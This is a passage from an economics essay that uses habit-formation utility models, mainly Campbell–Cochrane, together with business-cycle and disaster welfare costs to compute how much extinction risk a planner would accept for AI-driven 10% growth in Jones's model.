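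Jobs are the most obvious explanation, other than habits, for why people might report higher well-being when the economy grows. Recessions put people out of work, and unemployment makes people unhappy for reasons that have little to do with what they are used to consuming. Expectations are another possible explanation. Someone who reports high well-being in a boom may be looking forward to a higher income. Jones's model already counts that income when it arrives, so adding a separate benefit for growth would then count it twice.

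If habits do cause the asymmetry, the AI boom looks less attractive. A straight line fitted to recessions and booms together would overstate the benefit of raising growth from 2% to 10%, because part of its slope comes from the pain of shrinking. Ordinary business cycles are also weak evidence about 10% growth that lasts for decades.

Research on wages avoids some of these problems because researchers can hold the job constant. In 1991 George Loewenstein and Nachum Sicherman asked people to choose between jobs that differed only in how the same total pay was spread over several years. Most preferred rising pay, although with falling pay they could have invested the early money and ended up with more. The preference for rising payments was weaker when the money was rent from a property instead of a wage. Habit could explain the preference for rising pay, but it should make the preference just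 as strong for rent, because money buys the same consumption wherever it comes from. People may also see a rising wage as a sign of success, or want protection against spending too much early on.

The indirect evidence from saving is also mixed. *Saving and Growth* examined household surveys from the United States, Britain, Taiwan and Thailand and found that the habit model implies only very small effects of growth on saving. Much of the pattern that Overland and colleagues set out to explain with habits would then remain unexplained. The stock-market evidence has a weakness too. Chapman (2002), in *Does Intrinsic Habit Formation Actually Resolve the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, found that the success of Constantinides's model depends on data from before 1948, when consumption growth behaved very differently.

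Dynan (2000), in *Habit Formation in Consumer Preferences*, looked for habits in the spending of individual American households. If people are attached to what they consumed last year, they should adjust their spending gradually, so a household's consumption growth in one year should help predict its growth in the next. She found no sign of this in annual data on food or in several broader measures of consumption that she constructed.

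Dynan's result counts against a strong habit based on a household's own past consumption. It is weaker evidence about a reference based on other people's past consumption, because a household's own spending history doesn't show it. If both effects are weak (a = 0.1, for example), the delay raises the log-utility cutoff only from 34.3% to 34.5%.

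## The Campbell–Cochrane habit model

In the slow-habit examples above, the standard was about half of consumption. In *By Force of Habit*, Campbell and Cochrane (1999) fitted a slow habit to the American stock market, and their standard is about 94% of consumption. If their model describes how people feel about consumption, growth that reaches everyone is worth very little, and the risk cutoff for 10% growth falls from 4.9% to about 0.3%.

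### The stock-market facts

Besides the high average return on stocks, the model had to explain how returns and prices vary over time. Investors seem to demand a larger premium for holding stocks at the bottom of a recession than at the top of a boom. When stock prices are low relative to dividends, returns over the next several years tend to be high. Prices also swing much more than later changes in dividends or interest rates can justify.

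The standard utility function already struggles to explain the average premium on stocks. In postwar data, the average yearly premium was about half its standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies. Consumption growth had a standard deviation of only 1.2 percentage points. For people with such steady consumption to be so wary of stocks, CRRA utility needs a risk aversion (γ) of at least 41. But people with a γ of 41 would also want to borrow heavily because they expect to be richer later. Unless they cared more about the future than the present, the safe interest rate would have to exceed 90% a year to stop them, whereas the actual rate was about 1%.

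### Consumption above the habit

Campbell and Cochrane use the difference form and subtract an external habit, X, which follows everyone's past consumption. The surplus-consumption ratio, S = (C − X)/C, is the share of consumption that lies above the habit. Individual risk aversion is

R = γ/S,

so people become more cautious as consumption falls towards the habit.

Rather than writing down how X moves, the paper specifies how S moves:

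log S next period = (1 − φ) log S̄ + φ log S + λ(S) × (consumption growth − g).

Here S̄ is the steady-state value of S, g is expected growth, and φ measures how slowly S returns to S̄ after a disturbance. The sensitivity function, λ(S), determines how strongly S reacts when consumption grows faster or slower than expected:

λ(S) = (1/S̄) × √(1 − 2(log S − log S̄)) − 1,

or zero once S has reached its maximum.

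This function makes the safe interest rate constant. In a recession, people expect better times and want to borrow, which raises the rate, but they also face more uncertainty and want to save, which lowers it. The function makes S just volatile enough in bad times for these two effects to cancel. It also keeps the habit from reacting at once to small changes in consumption near the steady state.

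These requirements leave only one possible steady state:

S̄ = σ × √(γ/κ),

where σ is the standard deviation of consumption growth and κ is the yearly rate at which S returns to normal. The paper sets σ to 1.5%. (The 1.2 points above are lower because they compare yearly averages.) It sets φ to 0.87 a year to match how slowly stock prices return to normal relative to dividends, which corresponds to a κ of 13.9%. It sets γ to 2 to match the ratio of the stock premium to its standard deviation. S̄ is then 0.015 × √(2/0.139) = 0.057. Nobody measured how much of their consumption people take for granted. The 5.7% follows from three numbers about markets and national consumption.

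With these values, the model gives an average premium of 6.6%, against 6.7% in the postwar data, and a standard deviation of 15.2%, against 15.7%. The calibration targeted only the ratio of the two. When Campbell and Cochrane fed a century of actual consumption data into the model, with a separate calibration for the prewar years, it reproduced the stock boom of the 1920s and the long decline of the 1970s. It did worst in the early 1990s, when it predicted falling prices but prices rose.

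### Small losses, large fears

At the steady state, individual risk aversion (R) is 2/0.057, or about 35. Someone with an R of 35 would give up 0.17% of their consumption to avoid a coin toss that would raise or lower it by 1%, compared with 0.01% for someone with an R of 2. A person at the steady state would refuse any gamble with even a small chance of losing 5.7% of their consumption, whatever the prize, because that loss would leave them with nothing above the habit.

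People in the model become even more cautious in a recession. If everyone's consumption suddenly fell about 3% below its expected path, S would halve and R would rise to 70. At the highest S the model allows, 0.094, R is 21. For gambles over wealth rather than one year's consumption, Campbell and Cochrane put steady-state risk aversion even higher, at about 80.

These levels of risk aversion are far above the limit of about 2 that Chetty inferred from data on working hours. In defense of high risk aversion, Campbell and Cochrane argue that most intuitions about it come from asking people about enormous bets outside their experience. They add that no model of identical people had yet explained the equity premium over both short and long periods with low risk aversion.

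### Why steady growth leaves S unchanged

A surprise in consumption has a large effect on S. If consumption is 1% higher than expected and the habit has not yet moved, the whole 1% goes into the surplus, which rises from 5.7% to 6.6% of consumption. About half of that increase is gone after five years.

Expected growth has no such effect. When consumption grows at g, the last term in the equation for S is zero, so S stays at 5.7% and the habit grows at the same rate as consumption. The surplus is then 0.057 × C, so a planner comparing steady growth paths has ordinary CRRA utility with a curvature of 2, even though individual risk aversion is 35. The earlier formula for the difference form, s = (1 − a)R, gives the same social curvature, since 0.057 × 35 is 2.

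The comparison weight, a, is 0.943, far above the survey average of about 0.5. When everyone receives an extra dollar, the standard each person compares against rises by about 94 cents, so only 5.7% of the dollar's private value remains.

### The extinction cutoff

The cutoff comes from putting these numbers into Jones's published model. Neither he nor Campbell and Cochrane made this calculation. With a year of life worth 6 years of consumption today, each person's yearly utility is

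U(C) = 6 + 0.057 × (1 − 1/C).

Unlimited wealth would raise it to 6.057, an increase of less than 1%. In Jones's own calculation with γ = 2, the increase was one sixth.

With an effective discount rate of 2%, average utility over the whole future is 6 + 0.057 × 0.02/0.04 = 6.0285 at 2% growth and 6 + 0.057 × 0.10/0.12 = 6.0475 at 10% growth. The cutoff is 1 − 6.0285/6.0475, or 0.31%. For infinite consumption, the cutoff is 1 − 6.0285/6.057, or 0.47%.

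| Utility function, γ = 2 | Cutoff for 10% growth | Cutoff for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| Difference form, a = 0.5, s = 2 | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| Campbell–Cochrane steady state | 0.31% | 0.47% |

This assumes that people come to expect 10% growth as soon as it begins. If the habit equation still used 2% as the expected rate, growth would exceed expectations in every year of the boom, and S would rise within about a year to 0.0935, close to its maximum. The cutoff would still be only about 0.37%, because even a much larger surplus can't raise utility above 6.057.

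The calculation also ignores fluctuations in S. Because γ is 2, a fall in S lowers utility more than an equal rise increases it. The average of 1/S over the distribution that the model's equations imply is about a fifth higher than its steady-state value. Including the fluctuations therefore increases the distance to the utility ceiling by roughly a fifth and raises the cutoff for 10% growth to about 0.4%.

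The model's discount rate is 11.7%, much higher than Jones's, which means people in it value next year's utility at 89% of this year's. They have to be this impatient because they fear recessions so much that, without impatience, they would save enough to push the safe interest rate to about −10%. Using 11.7% instead of 2% hardly changes the cutoff for 10% growth, which becomes 0.30%, but it raises the cutoff for infinite consumption to 0.80% because an impatient planner cares more about getting the wealth at once.

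### What a recession does to the value of life

If life has a fixed value, a recession should change how much people will pay to protect it. Suppose the constant in the utility function stays at the level that makes v equal 6 in normal times. Yearly utility is then 6.057 − 0.057²/(S × C), and the private value of an extra unit of consumption is (0.057/S)²/C².

When S halves and C hardly changes, utility drops only from 6 to 5.94, but an extra unit of consumption becomes four times as valuable. The value of a year of life therefore falls to 5.94/4, or about 1.5 years of consumption. Almost all of this fall comes from the higher value of extra consumption, since people enjoy life nearly as much as before.

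When S is half its normal level, the planner accepts twice as much extinction risk, because a 1% rise in everyone's consumption adds twice as much utility while extinction destroys almost the same amount. The acceptable risk doubles rather than quadruples because the share of the private value that remains when everyone gains also halves. In the table, S stays at the level shown.

| S | Individual risk aversion (R) | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Risk worth taking for 1% more consumption |
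|---|---|---|---|
| 0.094 (maximum) | 21 | 16 | 1 in 17,400 |
| 0.057 (steady state) | 35 | 6 | 1 in 10,500 |
| 0.040 | 50 | 2.9 | 1 in 7,400 |
| 0.0285 (half the steady state) | 70 | 1.5 | 1 in 5,200 |

A decision about permanently faster growth changes much less, because S recovers while the growth continues. A planner who decides when S is at half its usual value should accept a 0.34% risk for 10% growth, instead of 0.31%.

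If measured values of life moved like this, the figure of $10 million for an American life would fall to about $2.5 million in a recession that cut consumption by 3%. A worker who normally earns an extra $1,000 a year for a 1-in-10,000 risk of death would accept the same risk for $250. In a strong boom, that extra pay would approach $2,700. Jones bases his starting value of 6 on a typical estimate for Americans today, but no estimate would stay typical for long if values swung this much. A fourfold drop in danger pay should be easy to notice, so anyone who takes the model literally needs to show that one has happened.

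If measured values of life don't fall in recessions, the constant can't stay fixed, and the planner's conclusion reverses. If v is still 6 when S has halved, the planner should accept half the normal risk, about 1 in 21,000, for a small gain. We can't tell from the stock market whether the constant is fixed, because it doesn't affect asset prices.

### Can stock prices reveal what growth is worth?

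There is a reasonable case for using the Campbell–Cochrane utility function and giving it more weight than one an analyst picked for convenience. It is based on the behaviour of investors, who back their choices with large amounts of their own money, whereas survey answers cost respondents nothing. The model also accounts for several facts that Campbell and Cochrane didn't use to set its parameters, such as how well price–dividend ratios predict returns.

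But as Abel's pure-ratio economy showed, a utility function can fit asset prices and still be wrong about the value of growth. Ljungqvist and Uhlig (2009), in *Optimal Endowment Destruction under Campbell-Cochrane Habit Formation*, found that destroying some consumption could raise welfare in the monthly version of the model. Campbell and Cochrane (2015) replied with a broader point in *The Fragile Benefits of Endowment Destruction*. Adding any function of average consumption to everyone's utility leaves every price unchanged. No individual can change the average, so the addition affects nobody's choices, but it can completely change what a planner should do.

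For example, suppose we add 0.943 × (1 − 1/C) to yearly utility, where C is average consumption as a multiple of today's. This term could represent the pleasure of living in a rich society with good hospitals and safe streets. It is zero today, so a year of life is still worth 6 years of consumption. But yearly utility under steady growth becomes 7 − 1/C, as in Jones's calculation, and the cutoff returns to 4.9%. The same stock prices are therefore compatible with cutoffs of 0.3%, 4.9% and many other values.

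The cutoff also depends on the data used to fit the model. Campbell and Cochrane used γ = 2 to fit the years after 1947, but they needed a γ of about 0.7 to fit the record since the late nineteenth century, when consumption was more volatile and stocks returned less per unit of risk. The lower γ puts social curvature below 1. With a discount rate of 2%, welfare under 10% growth is then infinite, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. A higher discount rate would make welfare finite, but the longer record does not support a cutoff near 0.3%.

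Campbell and Cochrane concede that a habit only about 5% below consumption "may seem rather extreme". They had chosen the period and definitions that give the smoothest consumption and the highest premium. They say a less ambitious fit produces similar price movements with a considerably larger surplus. At S = 0.2 and γ = 2, the cutoff for 10% growth would be 1.1%.

Campbell and Cochrane also don't insist that individuals have this utility function. Constantinides and Duffie had shown that a market can behave as if it had a single, very risk-averse investor even when the actual investors have ordinary CRRA utility and low risk aversion. These investors fear stocks because recessions cause some of them large income losses that they can't insure against. In that case, most of the private value of growth might not be lost to comparison.

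Two rival theories explain the high stock premium without any habit. Thomas Rietz suggested in 1988 that investors fear a small chance of an economic disaster that may never have occurred in the data. Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron proposed in 2004 that investors fear small but lasting changes in growth prospects. Their approach, known as long-run risk, uses preferences that separate risk aversion from the willingness to shift consumption between years. It has the awkward implication that people would pay a great deal just to learn about their future consumption sooner. In *The Habit Habit* (2016), Cochrane surveys such models and finds that many reflect the same rough ideas, each with strengths and weaknesses.

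The rival theories fit stock prices similarly but have different implications for the extinction gamble. If investors fear disasters and have ordinary CRRA utility with, say, γ = 4, the planner's cutoff is 1.0%, three times the habit model's. Under long-run risk, we may learn little from a high stock premium about how fast the value of extra consumption falls once humanity has survived. An analyst therefore has to decide which theory is right before using stock prices to assess the gamble.

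### Newer evidence on markets and investors

If risk aversion rises as consumption approaches the habit, a given shock should move the equity premium more in a recession than in a boom. *Testing External Habits in an Asset Pricing Model* looked for this pattern in postwar American data and found no significant difference between recessions and booms. The paper treats this as evidence against external habits, though the small number of postwar recessions makes such a difference hard to detect.

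Other market evidence is more favourable. Galindo Gil (2025), in *The role of external habits and preferences heterogeneity*, combines an external habit with differences in risk aversion between people to explain how the yields on claims to dividends vary with the number of years until payment. A measure based on habit helped to predict this variation in yields, as did borrowing, which indicates how much people's risk aversion differs. But the successful model contains both features, so its success doesn't support the 1999 version on its own.

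Campbell, Pflueger and Viceira (2020), in *Macroeconomic Drivers of Bond and Equity Risks*, developed a newer habit model that fits more easily into standard models of the whole economy. In *Bond-Stock Comovements*, a 2025 paper revised in February 2026, Campbell and colleagues report that US government bonds and stocks tended to move together in the late twentieth century and in opposite directions afterwards. The relationship, in either direction, is usually stronger when risk premia are high. Changing risk aversion could produce this pattern by magnifying movements in both markets, but the paper surveys several theories.

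Option prices pose a harder problem. They show how much investors would pay for protection against large market swings, and they imply a minimum size for the stock premium. *Looking for Risk* (Jung and Marin, 2026) finds that models which explain the premium through high risk aversion tend to put this minimum too low. That seems to apply to a model with an R of 35. Adding disasters doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In an example with disasters, a change that raised the premium by one percentage point raised the minimum by only a tenth of a point.

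*The Variance Risk Premium in Equilibrium Models* keeps the habit but assumes a constant price of risk, meaning the compensation investors demand for each unit of risk. The amount of risk varies instead. If this model is right, large swings in stock premia are much weaker evidence that recessions double people's fear of a given loss.

Studies of individuals challenge the 1999 calibration in a different way. Anthony Lynch and a co-author argue that household evidence calls for a surplus that returns to normal much faster than in the original model. In the 1999 equations, speed has a surprisingly large effect on the extinction cutoff. The steady-state reward for risk is roughly √(γκ), so if κ doubles from 13.9% to 27.8%, γ has to halve to 1 to keep that reward unchanged. S̄ then falls to 0.0285. Even though the surplus is smaller, the cutoff for 10% growth rises from 0.31% to 1.9%, because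 utility no longer has a ceiling, and for infinite consumption it rises to 100%. (This is not a result from Lynch's model, which also changes how consumption grows.)

The most direct objection comes from *External Habit Persistence and Individual Portfolio Choice* (2025), which argues that a person with difference-form utility must hold every distinct asset that the people in their reference group hold. Suppose one colleague owns shares in Air New Zealand and another doesn't. If the shares rise far enough, the first colleague's spending will raise the habit level above what the second can afford. Since utility is undefined below the habit, the second must buy the shares too, however unlikely such a rise is.

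Real colleagues don't own identical lists of stocks. The proof relies on returns that have no upper limit, so the result may reflect how the formula fails in extreme cases more than how people compare themselves with others in everyday life. But the problem remains when the reference group is small, and the paper concludes that this kind of habit is unlikely to describe individual investors, even if it describes the market as a whole. That is a problem for a planner who adds up the welfare of individuals and so needs a utility function that describes them.

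## Pricing fluctuations and disasters short of extinction

Jones's gamble has two outcomes, faster growth or extinction. An AI transition could also bring a financial crash, a long slump or a collapse that most people survive. To include these outcomes, an analyst must measure the welfare loss from unstable consumption in the same units as the loss from extinction. Habit formation barely changes the loss from unstable consumption when consumption dips by a few per cent, but can change it enormously when consumption falls by half.

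### Lucas's calculation

In 1987 the Chicago economist Robert Lucas calculated what people would pay to get rid of the business cycle. Lucas, in *Macroeconomic Priorities*, his 2003 address to the American Economic Association, repeats the exercise with newer data. One consumer's spending grows along a steady trend but lands randomly above or below it each year. A second consumer spends the same on average and never leaves the trend. The cost of fluctuations is the percentage by which the first consumer's spending would have to rise, every year, to make the two equally well off. With CRRA utility it is about

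½ × γ × σ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of consumption around its trend. The cost exists because a bad year hurts more than an equally good year helps, and γ measures how much more.

Between 1947 and 2001, σ for American consumption per person was 3.2%. With log utility, the cost is 0.5 × 0.032², or 0.05% of consumption, which is about $20 a year for someone who spends $40,000. Lucas's 1987 estimate was lower, at 0.008%, because he measured consumption against a trend that bends to follow the data, which cut σ to 1.3% (Barlevy 2005, *The cost of business cycles and the benefits of stabilization*). Raising γ to 4 increases the 0.05% estimate to only 0.2%. By comparison, Lucas estimates that ending steady 10% inflation is worth 1% of income.

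Lucas also argues against a much higher γ. In the standard model, the return on capital equals people's impatience plus γ times the growth rate. With a return of 5% and growth of 2%, γ can't exceed 2.5 unless people care more about the future than the present. But this argument is about growth that everyone shares, so it limits social curvature (s), while individual risk aversion (R) could be higher.

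Comparison also changes the cost of the business cycle itself. If the reference moves instantly with everyone's consumption, s replaces γ in the formula. For R = 2 and a = 0.5, everyone together would give up 0.10% of consumption to avoid the cycle without comparison, 0.08% in the ratio form and 0.05% in the difference form. This calculation is not Lucas's. One person giving up consumption alone would give up half as much in the ratio and difference forms. If the reference moves slowly, a recession leaves people below a reference that hasn't yet fallen. Individual risk aversion then determines the loss, and one person acting alone would give up 0.10%, the same as without comparison.

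### Why later estimates disagree

Later economists have put the cost of fluctuations anywhere from 0.004% of consumption to 30%, or from $1.60 a year to $12,000.

The lowest figure, listed as 0.004% in Barlevy's survey, comes from a model with habits. Otrok (2000), in *On Measuring the Welfare Cost of Business Cycles*, objected that researchers who found large costs had chosen their preference parameters with little discipline. He built a business-cycle model in which utility can depend on past as well as present consumption, then used Bayesian methods to estimate which preferences would make the model economy fluctuate as the real one does. The estimated link between past and present consumption differed greatly from the forms others had assumed, and the cost was close to Lucas's.

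Alvarez and Jermann (2004), in *Using Asset Prices to Measure the Cost of Business Cycles*, estimated the value of steadier consumption without choosing a utility function. Investors can buy assets with many different risks, so market prices show what they would pay for slightly steadier consumption. They estimated that removing ordinary business-cycle fluctuations would be worth between 0.08% and 0.49% of lifetime consumption. Removing all uncertainty would be worth far more, and Lucas reports an estimate of around 30% from an earlier version of their paper.

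These two results differ because of how long the bad times last. Barlevy notes that American consumption per person grew about 3% a year in the 1960s and about 2% in the rest of the postwar period. Stocks did poorly when trend growth was low, and Alvarez and Jermann infer that investors demand a high premium mainly because they fear long periods of slow growth. A crash followed by a quick recovery therefore does little harm by this measure, while an AI transition that left people on a permanently lower path would do great harm.

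Otrok's estimate is so low partly because he used data on output and spending, which may reveal little about how much people fear risk, instead of asset prices. Thomas Tallarini, whose work Lucas describes, used a utility function that separates risk aversion from the willingness to shift consumption between years. He found that risk aversion had almost no effect on output and spending in his model, so he could set it at 100 to match the stock premium. With that value, people would give up about 10% of their consumption to avoid fluctuations.

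Lopez (2023), in *Welfare Implications of Asset Pricing Facts*, reaches a similar conclusion with Campbell–Cochrane habits. He can set up his model so that output and inflation behave almost exactly as in a textbook model with CRRA utility, but the people in it are far more averse to fluctuations. A central bank that minimised swings in consumption instead of targeting inflation would benefit them as much as a 25% increase in consumption.

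Lucas objects that nobody has found risk aversion of 50 or 100 outside financial markets, for example in insurance deductibles, individual investment portfolios or the extra pay in jobs with uncertain earnings. Deductibles are a poor example because the home insurance customers Sydnor studied paid so much to lower theirs, but Chetty's evidence on working hours supports Lucas.

Lopez also disputes the view that investors fear only lasting losses. Using option and bond prices from 1994 to 2018, he estimates that people would on average give up half a percentage point of next year's growth to remove uncertainty about next year's consumption. In the 2001 and 2007–2009 recessions, they would have given up two to three points. He acknowledges that the sample is small and that some of these assets may be hard to trade, so the average pattern remains in dispute.

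Campbell and Cochrane had noted in 1995 that a model which explains the stock premium must also imply important welfare costs. How large the costs are in their model depends on who pays. Because swings in the surplus-consumption ratio raise the average of 1/S by about a fifth, people would give up a sixth of their surplus to stop them. For someone paying alone, a sixth of a 5.7% surplus is about 1% of consumption. If everyone pays and the habit comes down too, the surplus falls by a sixth only when consumption does, so people would give up 17%. (Neither figure is Campbell and Cochrane's.)

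Losses also differ widely between households. Lucas reports results from Per Krusell and Anthony Smith, who modelled households that differ in wealth and luck in employment. The average gain from removing the business cycle was about 0.1% of consumption, but for unemployed people with little wealth it was 4%. Comparison with others would make such losses worse. When a worker loses a job and the neighbours keep theirs, the worker's consumption falls while the reference level stays high however long the worker waits. An AI transition that displaced a minority of workers would cause this kind of loss.

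### Rare disasters and competing threats

Lucas's formula describes small, temporary swings. In *Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs* (2009), Robert Barro considered economic collapses as large as those in wars and depressions. He used recursive utility, as Tallarini did, and matched the equity premium with risk aversion of only 3 to 4. In his model, society would give up about 20% of GDP every year to eliminate rare disasters, compared with 1.5% to eliminate ordinary fluctuations.

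A simpler calculation with CRRA utility shows why the welfare loss is so large. Suppose γ is 2, the discount rate is 2% and consumption grows at 2%, but each year also brings a 2% chance of a permanent 30% fall. Without disasters, welfare falls short of its ceiling by 1/0.04, or 25. A 30% fall increases the remaining shortfall by 43%, so the yearly 2% chance lowers the denominator by 0.02 × 0.43, to 0.0314, and raises the shortfall to 31.8. Cutting everyone's consumption by 21% forever would also raise it from 25 to 31.8, so people would give up 21% of their consumption to remove the threat.

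With R = 2, a = 0.5 and a reference that adjusts immediately, the answer rises to 24% in the ratio form and 30% in the difference form. It rises because lower social curvature makes disasters in the distant, richer future matter more.

Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck studied what to do about several threats at once in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), which uses CRRA utility. If a second, identical threat joins the one above, removing either of them is worth 27% of consumption instead of 21%, because the remaining threat makes the future poorer. Removing both is worth 43%. If removing each threat costs 25% of consumption, either project is worthwhile alone, but paying 25% twice takes 44% of consumption, so doing both is worse than doing neither. (These numbers are illustrative and do not come from their paper.) A society deciding how much to spend on preventing AI-driven extinction should therefore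 also consider what it will spend on preventing crashes.

In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2021), Martin and Pindyck added deaths and converted them into an equivalent loss of consumption using the value of a statistical life. They found that people would give up 10% or more of yearly consumption to avoid major pandemics. Jones's value of life, under which a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, allows a similar conversion. Under CRRA with γ = 2, a 30% slump is equivalent to losing 0.43 years of consumption for each year it lasts, which is as bad as losing 7% of the population for the same period.

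### When consumption reaches the habit

None of Barro's or Martin and Pindyck's calculations includes a habit. To see what difference one makes, suppose everyone's consumption suddenly falls while the reference stays at its old level. With a = 0.5 and R = 2, yearly utility in the difference form is

6 + 0.5 × log((c − 0.5)/0.5),

where c is consumption as a multiple of its level before the fall. Under CRRA it is 7 − 1/c. The ratio form gives the same values as CRRA while the reference is fixed, because individual risk aversion stays at 2 however far consumption falls.

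The table shows the loss for each year of the slump, in years of normal consumption. The two right-hand columns show the loss after the reference has fully adjusted.

| Fall in consumption | CRRA, or ratio with fixed reference | Difference, fixed reference | Ratio, after adjustment | Difference, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
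| 45% | 0.82 | 1.15 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 49% | 0.96 | 1.96 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 1.00 | Unbounded | 0.41 | 0.35 |

For a 10% fall in consumption, it hardly matters whether utility depends on the ratio of consumption to habit or the difference between them, so data on ordinary recessions are of little use for choosing between the two forms. For a 45% fall, the difference form gives a loss 40% larger than CRRA does. At 50%, consumption reaches the habit and the loss under the difference form becomes infinite.

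Extinction lowers utility by only 6 for each year of life lost. Under the difference form, a crash that halves everyone's consumption is therefore worse than everyone's death, even if the crash lasts only a month and kills no one. A planner with this utility function would accept certain extinction to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of such a crash. If the crash could also happen without AI, the options with and without AI would both have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the calculation couldn't rank them.

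The standard calculation already has a milder version of the problem. With γ = 2 and v = 6, utility reaches zero, the value of death, when consumption falls by 86%. For Jones's average American that means about $5,700 a year, and much of the world's population lives on less. Economists' estimates of the value of life come from small risks to fairly prosperous people, so they are a poor guide to whether life in great poverty is worth living.

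In Campbell and Cochrane's model, habit falls as consumption approaches it, which keeps the loss finite, but the smaller surplus of consumption over habit makes large falls look even worse. If their yearly equation applied to a crash within a single year, a 23% fall would make utility negative. With a 30% fall, the first-year loss alone would equal about 30 years of consumption. They fitted the model to decades in which consumption never fell nearly that much, so these figures mainly show how badly it extrapolates.

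### Ways to repair the formula

The simplest fix is to let the habit adapt during the crash. With a habit speed θ of 0.2, the utility loss from a halving of consumption peaks at 1.5 if the fall is spread evenly over one year, and at 1.0 if it is spread over three. After a sudden, permanent 45% drop in consumption, adaptation reduces the loss from 1.15 to 0.85 after one year and 0.48 after five. But adaptation can't prevent the problem when consumption suddenly falls by 50%, because utility is already minus infinity before the habit starts to adjust.

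Another fix is to set a minimum surplus, so that people always feel that at least a small share of their consumption is above the habit. The result then depends almost entirely on that minimum. The loss from halving consumption is 1.15 if the minimum is a tenth of consumption and 2.3 if it is a hundredth. An analyst cannot use ordinary recessions to decide which minimum to choose.

Setting a floor at the utility of death also removes the infinity, but it makes utility drop abruptly when the fall reaches 50%. A 49% fall would still lower utility by 1.96 for each year it lasts, and a 50% fall would lower it by 6. Falls of 50% and 90% would then be equally bad, so a planner facing a 50% fall would risk a far deeper one for any chance of recovery.

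The ratio form avoids the problem for any fall that leaves people with something to consume, but it loses the extra caution that made the difference form attractive. The utility functions that Johansson-Stenman and Sterner use offer a compromise. With ω = 0.5, halfway between the difference and the ratio, and the same a and R, utility still becomes minus infinity, but only when consumption has fallen by 75%.

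### Adding a crash to the AI gamble

Once the loss is finite, a temporary crash changes the risk cutoff very little. In Jones's model with 10% growth, suppose a surviving society has a one-in-five chance of spending the first five years at 70% of today's consumption before rejoining the path it would otherwise have followed. The reference stays at today's level during those five years. Under CRRA with γ = 2, this lowers expected welfare with AI from 341.7 to 341.1 and the cutoff from 4.9% to 4.7%.

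A lasting failure matters more. Suppose instead that there is a one-in-five chance that consumption falls by 30% for good and then grows at only 2%. Welfare in that case is 350 − 25/0.7, or 314.3. Expected welfare with AI becomes 0.8 × 341.7 + 0.2 × 314.3 = 336.2, and the cutoff is 1 − 325/336.2, or 3.3%. The table gives the same calculations for the ratio and difference forms with R = 2 and a = 0.5. In the last column, the reference adjusts immediately.

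| Utility function | No crash | One-in-five chance of a five-year crash | One-in-five chance of a permanent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRRA | 4.9% | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Ratio form | 5.7% | 5.5% | 4.2% |
| Difference form | 23.5% | 23.4% | 19.4% |

The five-year crash has so little effect because extinction also destroys all later years. This agrees with Alvarez and Jermann's finding that lasting losses reduce welfare much more than temporary ones. If the crash were 50% instead of 30%, the cutoff under CRRA would be 4.6%. Under the difference form with a fixed reference, the planner would then refuse the AI even if it carried no extinction risk.

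### Commitments instead of habits

People may behave as if they had habits even when their tastes never change. Chetty and Szeidl, in *Consumption Commitments*, trace habit-like behaviour to spending that is costly to adjust. A family with a mortgage can't give up part of its house to save money, so when its income falls a little, it cuts back on food, clothes and holidays instead.

This can closely resemble a habit. Suppose a household spends half its money on its home and half on everything else, with log utility for each. If total consumption falls by 10% and the household keeps its home, it must cut other spending by 20%. Its risk aversion is therefore 2, although its underlying curvature is 1. As long as it doesn't move, its loss from any fall is the same as in the difference form with a = 0.5 and R = 2.

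The two explanations part ways when the fall is large, because a household can move. If moving costs 5% of a year's normal consumption, the household prefers to move once consumption has fallen by more than about 27%. A 45% fall then costs it 0.69 in the first year, compared with 1.15 under a fixed habit, and a 50% fall costs 0.80 instead of an infinite amount. Small losses therefore exaggerate how badly people would suffer in a large one. (The example is a simplification and does not come from Chetty and Szeidl.)

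Commitments are also consistent with Dynan's failure to find habits in household spending on food, which people can change from week to week. However, commitments may be harder to escape in a general crash. One family can sell its house and rent a flat, but if millions tried to do so at once, they would struggle to find buyers.

If commitments explain why people seem so cautious, the case for AI-driven growth also changes. A household that becomes much richer can move to a better home and enjoy nearly the full benefit of its wealth, and its neighbours' new houses don't make it worse off. Growth for everyone therefore keeps its full private value, and the factor 1 − a doesn't apply. In the example above, the right curvature for a large boom is 1, and Jones's cutoff for 10% growth would be 36%. An analyst who mistook this caution for the result of a difference-form comparison with other people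 would calculate a cutoff of 23.5%.

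## Whose valuation counts: individuals or a planner

In the slow-habit and Campbell–Cochrane calculations, the habit is external, meaning that other people's past consumption sets the reference. With an internal habit, each person's own past consumption sets it. National consumption figures may look similar either way, because when everyone grows richer together, a typical person's past consumption matches the average. But when someone consumes more, an external habit lowers other people's later utility, while an internal habit lowers that person's own.

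Jones's value of life comes from what individuals pay for safety. When deciding how much to pay, they may well consider their own future selves, but they have no reason to consider their neighbours' reference level.

### Three valuations of a lasting raise

In the ratio form with log utility, yearly utility is a constant plus log c − a log H. Consumption c grows at rate g, the reference H follows it at habit speed θ, and d is the discount rate. We then suppose that consumption is 1% higher in every future year.

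An individual who ignores any change in the reference gains 0.01 a year forever, which is worth 0.01/d today, or 0.5 if d = 2%.

A foresighted individual with an internal habit expects to get used to the extra consumption. After t years her reference will have risen by 1 − e^(−(θ+g)t) per cent, and she loses a times that amount. Adding up the years gives

0.01/d × [1 − a(θ + g)/(d + θ + g)].

With θ = 0.2, g = 2% and a = 0.5, the bracket is 0.54, so the raise is worth 0.27.

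A planner facing external habits gives the 1% raise to everyone. Each person's reference follows average consumption, so it rises on the same schedule, and the planner gets the same formula and the same 0.27. The planner and the foresighted individual agree as long as people are identical, everyone gets the same raise, and both use the same comparison weight, habit speed and discount rate. If the individual discounted at 3%, she would keep 56% of the raise's value instead of 54%, because the years after she got used to it would count for less.

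Turri calls people who ignore the reference "naive" and points out that the word covers two situations. If the habit is internal, they are making a mistake, because they misjudge their own future satisfaction. If it is external, they are right to take the reference as given, since no individual can change it, and the problem arises only because everyone does the same.

### What payments for safety already include

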